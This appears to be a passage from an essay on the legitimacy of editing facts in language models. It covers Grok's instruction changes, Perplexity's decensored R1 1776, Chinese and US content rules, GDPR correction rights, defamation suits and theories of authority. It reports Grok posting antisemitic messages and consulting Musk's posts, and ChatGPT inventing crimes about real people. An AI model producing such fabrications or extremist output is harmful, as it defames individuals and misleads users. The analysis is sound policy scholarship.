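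Rewriting the training text is a much bigger change than factual editing, because a new model learns everything from that text. Musk was right that the text is full of errors. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering it can work well, but they removed only text about a narrow area of biology. Correcting everything would mean deciding every disputed question in history and politics, and Musk had just shown that he would count an answer he disliked as an error. Having Grok do the rewriting adds another problem, because it would check the text against beliefs it had learned from the same text.

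xAI's next change was quicker and cheaper. In early July, it added instructions for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about politically incorrect claims and apologised. It blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

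If that explanation is right, xAI made Grok's public conduct this much worse without changing its weights. Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI changed the instructions again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs.

In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok. This is rewritten knowledge of a kind, but it is unclear whether xAI has retrained a model on a rewritten corpus. Musk's authority over all this came simply from owning the company. The published instructions provided a modest check, since outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims and see when xAI removed it. They could not have done this if xAI had made the same change by editing weights.

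### Altering somebody else's model

Companies can change an open-weight model they didn't make. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone alter it and publish the result. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that models from Chinese developers can be less useful abroad because they avoid topics the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. In February the American search company Perplexity released an altered version called R1 1776. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship.

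Perplexity used fine-tuning, not factual editing. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the method as specialised post-training, or further training after a model's main training run. Perplexity said its experts had identified about 300 censored topics and that it had trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages.

Perplexity claims on the download page, *R1 1776*, that the new model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". To test it, Perplexity collected more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer.

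That test can support the claim that R1 1776 is less evasive, but not that it is accurate or unbiased. A model that answered all 1,000 sensitive questions would get a perfect score for not evading, even if 200 of its answers were false in a way that flattered a different government. Perplexity also reported that R1 1776 kept its mathematical and reasoning abilities, and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares the two models on tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics. These tests would hardly detect a change in what the model writes about Taiwan.

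Most of the evidence about R1 1776 comes from the company that made it. A good independent test would have historians check the answers and would include equally awkward questions about other governments. It would also report the results for each language separately, because edits made in English to reduce toxicity often failed to carry over to other languages.

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing came closer to editing in November 2025, when it announced a compressed version of R1 without the censorship. It breaks the weights down into networks of smaller tables and says this lets it find and remove particular behaviour. It tested the result on only about 25 sensitive questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and the target was still a whole pattern of refusals rather than a single fact.

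DeepSeek's licence gave both companies the authority to change the model without asking DeepSeek. People who prefer the original can still download it, so nobody has to accept the change. Perplexity announced what it had done and why, but the licence would also have let it make the change in secret.

### Governments that set content rules

R1's silence on some topics reflects Chinese regulation as well as DeepSeek's own choices. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers have to uphold "core socialist values", and their models may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures also ban obscenity, discrimination and false information, so most developers share some of their aims. A provider that discovers illegal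 content has to stop it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities.

A 2024 technical standard set numerical requirements for this. A provider needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is asked. A developer therefore can't comply by making the model refuse everything about China. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

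The rules prescribe the result and leave most of the technique to the developer. Filtering training data, blocking keywords and training refusals can all help achieve that result. A factual edit could also help, but the rules don't require one.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models US federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, is that models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

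The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying policies. Agencies have to ask sellers for items such as a summary of the model and its limits, an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more detail, for example about system prompts and bias tests. Sellers don't normally have to hand over the model's weights. Neither the order nor the guidance requires factual editing.

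| | China's measures | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Services offered to the public | Models bought by federal agencies |
| Ground | The state's power to regulate | The government's choice as a customer |
| Standard | Core socialist values and a list of banned content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Evidence | Set tests, with quotas for refusals | Documents from the seller |
| If a model fails | The provider has to correct it and report the problem | The agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model |

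The American order is much narrower than the Chinese measures. A company can refuse to sell to the American government and otherwise operate as before, but it can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without following the Chinese measures. The American order is also gentler, since it involves requests for documents rather than quotas for refusals.

Still, the order itself falls short of the neutrality in its second principle. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" to keep out, but names no equivalent from the political right. People who share its view of diversity programmes may think this is simply accurate, while others will see a government using its budget to take a side. A developer may also find it cheaper to give every customer the model it changed for the government, which would affect people who never dealt with a federal agency.

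The two governments could easily reject each other's models. The original R1 would probably fail the American neutrality test, and R1 1776 would fail the Chinese refusal test.

### Personal rights to correction and erasure

If Velling lives in Europe, her best legal tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data about her corrected. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, for example when a company processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it, but this right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. A company normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the case is complex.

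Article 16 fits Velling's complaint but doesn't help Welling, whose conviction is real. She would have to argue for erasure against the public's interest in knowing about it. Kolpakov argues in *The AI right to unlearn* that the deeper purpose of the right to be forgotten is self-determination, a person's authority to decide when their past stops defining them. That describes what Welling wants, 20 years after her trial, better than what Velling wants, since Velling has no criminal past to leave behind.

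The closest real case to Velling's is Arve Hjalmar Holmen's. Holmen is a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were false, but his home town and the number of sons were correct. He complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) then took his case to Norway's data protection authority.

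The complaint relied on the duty of accuracy in Article 5. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for temporary limits on processing his data and suggested a fine. Even in this case, noyb asked for fine-tuning rather than factual editing.

"Delete" could mean two things in this case. OpenAI could delete the saved conversation containing ChatGPT's reply, like any other record. Changing the weights so that the model no longer produces the false accusation is harder. The model learned from careless blogs that Velling was a fraudster, but there is no sign that anybody wrote that Holmen was a murderer. The model probably generated that story from patterns in other crime reports. If so, there is no false document to filter out of the training data, and perhaps no single stored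 falsehood to edit.

An editor would also need to choose an answer to replace the false one. A full and accurate answer might include Holmen's town and family, which a private man may not want a chatbot to give to strangers. The best correction is probably for the model to say it has no information about him, even though that supplies no accurate data.

OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The update let ChatGPT search the web. In TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*, the privacy group accepts that the chatbot no longer calls Holmen a murderer but says the false information is still in the system. Outsiders can't check this. If the model invented the story, the remaining problem may be a tendency to invent such stories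 about obscure people, which is in some ways worse than one stored falsehood. The Norwegian authority doesn't appear to have published a decision.

### How OpenAI handles these requests

Four Canadian privacy regulators, one federal and three provincial, found out more about what happens to a request like Velling's. They published their findings in May 2026, after three years of investigation. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for correcting an error:

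1. OpenAI checks that the information is about the person who is asking.
2. It confirms that the model really did give the wrong answer.
3. It decides case by case what to do.
4. If it can't correct the error for technical reasons, it puts the person's details on a blocklist, which stops them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI handles deletion with the same blocklist and by filtering the information out of future training. It told the regulators that "untraining" a model to forget one person isn't currently feasible, because the weights contain no stored copy to remove.

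This is a fair account of deletion, judging by how often old answers can be recovered after an edit. It is less convincing for correction, because ROME and its successors can change what a model answers about one person. OpenAI could reply that these methods damage related facts and that researchers have tested them mostly on much smaller models. Those would be good reasons for caution, but they wouldn't show that OpenAI can't make the change.

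The regulators called the blocklist pragmatic but found gaps in it. It doesn't help people whose identity OpenAI can't match to the information, and someone with a common name may be unable to prove that a statement is about them. OpenAI is also the judge in its own case at every step of the procedure. The company told the regulators that it tries to balance privacy against public access to information. Courts and regulators usually strike that sort of balance, but here OpenAI strikes it first, and most people probably never appeal.

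Since the investigation began, OpenAI has started masking names, telephone numbers and similar details in its training data. It can now prompt the model to search the web before answering questions about someone who has asked for a correction. For public figures, it can now block one detail without blocking everything else about the person. The overview does not describe any edits to individual facts in a finished model.

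How often such errors occur depends heavily on the test. In PersonQA, a test OpenAI has used, models answer questions about people without searching the web. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that accuracy on it ranged from 15.5% to 70%, with an average of 41%. In newer tests, a GPT-5 model had a factual error rate of 3.7% on biographies without web search and 1.0% with it. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because PersonQA is designed to provoke mistakes. The newer tests also use notable people, about whom there is plenty of text, so they show little about someone like Holmen.

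The four regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI had done enough. The federal office considered the complaints justified but conditionally resolved, partly because OpenAI had retired the old models and masked data for the new ones. British Columbia and Alberta considered the central problem unresolved, because their laws require consent that OpenAI did not and could not obtain for data it had scraped from the web. Quebec's regulator considered its concerns about consent and retention unresolved and most of the others conditionally resolved. OpenAI rejected most of the findings but promised further steps, some due by early November 2026, and quarterly reports until it has finished.

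### Why deletion rights fit weights badly

Lawmakers wrote these rights with databases in mind, but a model's weights have no separate entries to correct. A developer can't guarantee that a corrected model will never repeat an error. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) leaves open whether each repetition would break the law, and whether a developer might then have to retrain the whole model.

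Lawyers also dispute whether weights are personal data. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, which would mean that people could exercise their rights only over its inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national authorities together, took a stricter view that December, saying that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and that authorities should decide this case by case.

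Under the board's draft guidelines of July 2026, which are open for comment until 30 October, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone (Mondaq's *Privacy Corner*, 2026). Someone who downloads a model might cite this to refuse deletion requests. That shouldn't help much against Velling, because a model that accuses her by name identifies her to everyone.

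Even if the rights do apply, nobody has settled how thoroughly data must be removed from a model. The strictest of several possible standards described by Hutson and colleagues is deleting the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission required something like this in 2021, when it made the photo company Everalbum destroy facial recognition models built from photos it had unlawfully kept. Hutson and colleagues consider this extreme when one person's data is a tiny part of the whole. A regulator might instead accept a reasonable effort with the best methods available, but they think it would probably still find a breach if the model could reproduce someone's exact home address afterwards.

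Hutson and colleagues consider it precarious to rely on output filters alone to comply with a deletion request, so a strict regulator might not accept OpenAI's blocklist. The Canadian federal office accepted a package that included a blocklist. The same technique can therefore satisfy one law but not another, and a developer with users in both places has to plan for the stricter law.

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, use a definition that could in principle settle how much forgetting is enough. It compares two ways of getting a model: unlearning the disputed data, and retraining without it. Training involves chance, so each way could produce many different models. For any set B of possible models, let μ(B) be the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set, and ν(B) the probability that retraining does. The unlearning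 method meets the standard if

μ(B) ≤ e^ε ν(B) + δ and ν(B) ≤ e^ε μ(B) + δ

for every B. When ε and δ are both zero, the two ways are equivalent. Suppose a regulator set ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, and retraining had a 2% chance of producing a model that accuses Velling. Unlearning could then have at most a 2.2% chance. But Marino and colleagues note that nobody can feasibly measure this for a large model, so researchers use rougher tests. A regulator could write the numbers into a rule and have no way to enforce them.

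Practical problems remain even with a clear standard. Hutson and colleagues mention a proposal to collect requests and update the model every few months. This is sensible for the developer but hard to reconcile with a one-month deadline. Smaller models already trained to imitate the original keep what they learned from it. Someone who compares a model's predictions before and after an update can sometimes work out whose data the developer removed, so granting Velling's request could draw attention to what she wanted people to forget.

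They suggest matching the remedy to the harm, with thorough removal for legally serious cases and filters for everyday protection. That seems right for Velling, because destroying a model over one false sentence would be disproportionate, and so would telling her that nothing can be done.

### Suing for defamation

People outside Europe have more often turned to defamation law, which lets someone sue over a false statement that damages their reputation. A lawsuit can lead to money or a settlement, but defamation law gives no general right to have a model's weights changed.

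Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal. He had been the whistleblower, so his case closely resembled Velling's. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write his name. This filter is crude because it also prevents ChatGPT from naming any other Brian Hood.

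Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and ChatGPT had warned that it makes mistakes. Under that reasoning, a warning can help protect a company from liability even if it doesn't correct the false answer.

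Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta had already responded by stopping the chatbot from answering questions about him, and a senior Meta executive apologised and conceded that this hadn't fixed the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias, but they didn't say that it had edited any fact in the model's weights.

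Starbuck's claim was about a false statement of fact, but the settlement went far beyond a correction and gave him a say in how a chatbot treats politics for all its users. No court decided that Meta AI was politically biased. Meta was free to choose its advisers, and Starbuck may have given it useful advice, but someone with the same complaint and no following would probably not have received even an apology.

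Starbuck sued Google over its models in October 2025. A few days later, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could easily ask it questions, and said it had never meant the model for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use Gemma, and the removal didn't affect copies already downloaded.

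### Modifying a model under EU law

The EU's AI Act doesn't require people to get permission before editing an open-weight model. Providers of general-purpose models do have duties under the Act, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, and anyone who modifies a model enough becomes a provider too.

The European Commission said in July 2025 that, as a rule of thumb, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. That person's duties then cover only the modification.

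R1 1776 shows how high this threshold is. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active weight per token. R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and puts the one-third threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁴. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 prompts came with 2,000 tokens of text and the model saw everything once, the fine-tuning took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/60,000 of the threshold. The true figure may be several times higher, but it would still be far below the threshold. A ROME edit, which takes seconds, uses even less computation.

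So the rule depends on how much work a modification takes, regardless of what it does. Somebody could plant a falsehood about vaccines in a popular model, or remove Welling's conviction from it, without becoming a provider. The threshold is sensibly meant to spare small companies and researchers from paperwork whenever they adapt a model, but editing takes so little work that the rule almost never applies to it.

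Stricter rules apply to high-risk uses, which include recruitment. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must manage risks and achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties, which now start in December 2027 for recruitment.

Marino and colleagues list six ways unlearning could help companies comply with the Act: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attempts to extract confidential data, undoing data poisoning (where someone plants harmful examples in the training data), limiting other harmful output, and respecting copyright. They count only methods that change the weights, so output filters don't qualify. They also doubt that unlearning can make up for breaking the Act's rules on training data, because they think the data itself has to meet those rules.

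They argue that a company can meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement by raising the model's accuracy to the appropriate level, without proving that the model has forgotten anything. Removing some of the bad examples may be enough, although a few studies suggest that removing only some can backfire. The GDPR's requirements are different. A screening tool that is right about 99 applicants in 100 might well be accurate enough under the AI Act, even if it wrongly calls Velling, the hundredth, a fraudster. She would still have her rights under the GDPR, which applies to anyone who processes personal data with a model, including a firm that only downloaded and modified it.

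## What would make an edit legitimate

Norah Welling can edit her real conviction out of an open-weight model and, if the licence allows it, may well have the legal right to publish the result. Most people would still think she should not be the one to decide what strangers learn about her crime. She would lack legitimate authority, meaning a right to make that decision for everyone it affects.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An employee who secretly alters a company's weights has the power but no legal right. Nora Velling has a strong claim to a correction but can't make one. A developer usually has both the power and the legal right to edit its own model, so it can easily assume it has the authority too.

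### What, how and who

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. An edit fits this definition because it changes what users come to believe and they can't undo the edit. Lazar asks what such power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. A good purpose answers only the first question. The second requires rules that people can know in advance, consistent treatment and a way to challenge decisions. The third is whether the people who hold the power have a right to it.

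Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) applies this to chatbots. Developers describe alignment, or training a model to act on human values, as governing the model. He argues that its real target is the user, because it removes options such as getting instructions for a bomb. In his view, companies at best address the "what" question and settle the rest themselves, in private.

Lazar's standards are less demanding when little is at stake, so a developer shouldn't have to satisfy all these requirements to correct a footballer's birthplace. But he also points out that decisions with a small effect on each person can give one company a great deal of power when it makes them for everybody.

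### Two requests

Velling's request for a correction can be compared with an invented case. In 1931, soldiers killed villagers in a province called Osterin. Surviving army orders show that officers planned the killings, and historians estimate that between 4,000 and 9,000 people died. Historians disagree about whether the killings meet the legal definition of genocide. A chatbot answers that the army massacred thousands of civilians. The country's present government asks the developer to change this to "clashes in which people on both sides died". An association of the victims' descendants asks for the answer to use the word "genocide".

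A decision-maker could claim authority over these requests on at least five grounds.

### Ownership and responsibility

The developer built the model, pays to run it and may have to answer for it in court. A newspaper doesn't need its readers' permission to print a correction, so perhaps a developer doesn't need its users' permission to edit a model. Lazar accepts that some people properly have sole authority over a domain and may decide matters within it however they like. A defender of ownership can argue that a company's product is such a domain. It would also be unfair to blame the developer for accusing Velling while denying it the right to stop doing so.

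Ownership is a poor justification for an edit because a chatbot from which millions of people learn history is not a private matter like a diary. Ownership also permits too much, since an owner could clear Welling on the same ground as Velling. Responsibility is a better justification, and it supports only edits that repair a harm for which the developer has to answer.

### Expert knowledge

Lazar cites the philosopher Richard Arneson for the view that the right to exercise power comes from using it competently. On that view, authority to edit belongs to whoever would edit best, such as a historian for Osterin or a toxicologist for questions about poisons, since people who know a subject make fewer mistakes about it. Patients accept something similar when they take the most effective medicine available even though nobody can explain why it works.

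Lazar replies that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He thinks the medical case is special because clinical trials can verify the treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Velling's case is fairly close, since anyone can check the court record. Historians can authenticate the orders from 1931, but no test can show which of several accurate descriptions a chatbot should give first. Somebody also has to choose the experts, and a government that wants a milder description will know some historians who agree with it.

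### The person harmed

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. Velling, for example, found the accusation, while the developer's testers had no reason to ask about her.

This gives her a claim to a hearing and, once someone has checked the facts, to a remedy, but not the right to write the answer herself. Welling also suffers when a chatbot mentions her conviction, even though the conviction is real. In the Osterin case, denial hurts the descendants, but a citizen of the present state could also face abuse for a crime committed before he was born. Harm is a good reason to review an answer, but it can't determine what the new answer should be when the people harmed want opposite things.

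### Public authorisation

Lazar argues that authority to govern has to come from the community that lives under it, through democratic procedures. If people can grant power and take it back, they remain the equals of those who hold it, and together they keep control of their shared life. By this standard, a company can't create its own authority. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he concludes that it lacks authority to govern, since it exists only because Facebook decided to create it.

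The usual objection is that majorities can be wrong or cruel. A practical difficulty is that nobody has held an election about a chatbot. The best-known attempt to approximate one is the experiment by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

### An experiment with public input

The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model rank possible answers against a written list of principles and then training it on those rankings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the scattered choices of paid raters. Anthropic had written the original list, and Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to write another.

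The sample represented the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. It also left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training couldn't meet, 275 statements remained.

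The researchers then grouped participants by how they had voted and found two groups. They scored each statement s by multiplying the chance of agreement in one group by the chance in the other:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement. With the published group sizes of 708 and 386, about 69% of people support it, so it would win an ordinary vote. Its score is only 0.27, far below the cut-off of 0.723. If both groups like a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each. (The group sizes add up to more than the 1,002 participants, which the paper doesn't explain.)

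The scoring gives a sizeable minority a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* oversimplifies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The veto protects minorities, but for Osterin it would also protect denial. If a third of the smaller group rejected a principle about calling planned killings massacres, the principle's score could not exceed 0.67, and it would drop out.

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public list had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. About half the concepts overlapped. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on people with disabilities, and mostly described good conduct instead of forbidding bad conduct. The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public list was less biased in all nine categories. General knowledge was nearly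 identical (72.3% and 72.4%), and so was school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). In the abstract, the researchers also call the models equivalent on harmlessness, although human raters slightly favored the model trained on Anthropic's list, by a barely statistically significant margin.

The two models handled contested questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public model declined more often to give political opinions. In the Osterin case, the result therefore depends on whether the model treats the killings as a matter of evidence, like the moon landing, or as a matter of politics, and the list has no principle for deciding which it is.

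The experiment shows that a public can write workable rules for a chatbot at modest expense, but it is much weaker as a grant of authority. Anthropic chose to run it, the researchers decided which statements to discard, and the participants could not withdraw their approval later. The participants all lived in the United States, while the people with the most at stake in Osterin live elsewhere. The researchers also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its rules, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any one principle.

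### Choice among many models

People may not have to agree on how to edit a model. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society in which people form many communities with different rules and leave those they dislike. Open-weight models make something similar possible. One company can publish a model that uses the word "genocide" for an event, another can publish one that uses "massacre", and readers can choose between them.

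Lazar raises two problems with basing authority on consent to digital services. Consent counts only if there is a reasonable alternative to giving it, and people can't consent on behalf of others who are harmed. The second problem is decisive for Velling because she isn't the user. If an employer picks a model that calls her a fraudster, his free choice doesn't justify what happens to her. In the Osterin case, a reader who chooses the model that denies the massacre gets what he wants, but the descendants have to live among people who learned that history from it.

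Choice also requires people to know how the models differ, so it can justify differences that developers announce, such as a stricter or looser policy on swearing, but not hidden ones.

### Why the first request is easier

| Ground | Velling | Osterin |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and responsibility | Correct it, since the developer answers for the accusation | Use whichever wording suits the developer |
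| Expert knowledge | Correct it, since the records are clear | Keep the planned killings, but the experts split on "genocide" |
| Person harmed | Correct it, as she asks | The people affected want opposite changes |
| Public authorisation | Correct it, since almost any public would back a rule against false accusations | Depends on which country's public decides |
| Choice among models | Correct it, since users want accurate answers | Each side uses its own model |

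All five grounds lead to the same decision about Velling because a fact settles the matter and hardly anyone has a good reason to want the falsehood kept. The developer can therefore act without deciding which theory of authority is right. But that agreement depends on the court record being open. If the court had sealed its files, the experts would have nothing to check and the developer would have only Velling's word.

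The second request mixes a question of fact with a question of description. The army orders rule out "clashes in which people on both sides died" as an account of what happened, even if a few soldiers also died. Neither ownership nor a vote in the government's own country should override the historians on that question. The historians can't settle whether to use the word "genocide", because they disagree among themselves. The fairest answer would probably state that the army planned the killing of thousands of civilians, give the range of estimates, and report who calls it genocide and who disputes that. Adding this detail would improve the present answer, which is accurate but incomplete, whereas the government's requested edit would make it false.

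This would give historians some power to govern, but only over claims that others can check against published evidence, which is a much smaller power than choosing the words for everyone.

### Edits and visible rules

A developer could also respond to the government by publishing a rule, such as one requiring its chatbot to describe disputed killings in neutral terms. That might be a bad rule, but the descendants could read it and protest, as outsiders could with xAI's published instructions for Grok. But a developer can edit the weights without announcing it, and users can't see what the model answered last month.

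An edit also affects more products than a rule in one product's instructions does, because other businesses build on the same model. Their customers may never have heard of the developer that made the edit.

Lazar argues that secrecy can prevent authority, not just hide it. In his example, a town appoints 100 litter wardens at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a can. The town did choose her, but neither of you can show it, so Lazar concludes that the attempt to give her authority failed. He derives a publicity requirement from this, that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether the people who govern them do so properly. Even if a fair public process had approved the new wording on Osterin, a reader who couldn't discover this couldn't tell the approved edit from one that the government had bought.

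### The reply from ordinary training

One can reply that this is unfair to editing. A model's answer about Osterin already reflects thousands of unseen choices, such as which archives the developer collected, which languages it favoured and what its raters liked. Nobody approved those choices or could list them. Lazar observes that when GPT-4 refuses a request, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is a filter, the original training or the later fine-tuning. An edit, by contrast, has a target, a date, an old answer and a new one. If the worry is accountability, developers should perhaps make more of their changes by editing.

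I have no good answer to the first half of this reply and don't much need one, because the unedited model was never neutral. The second half is only partly right. An edit is easier to account for if the developer records it, but the technique doesn't require a record. A slant that nobody planned also differs morally from a change that somebody ordered to protect a reputation, even if the reader sees the same words. The reply does show that developers who edit can't claim that record-keeping is impossible, as they plausibly can for training as a whole.
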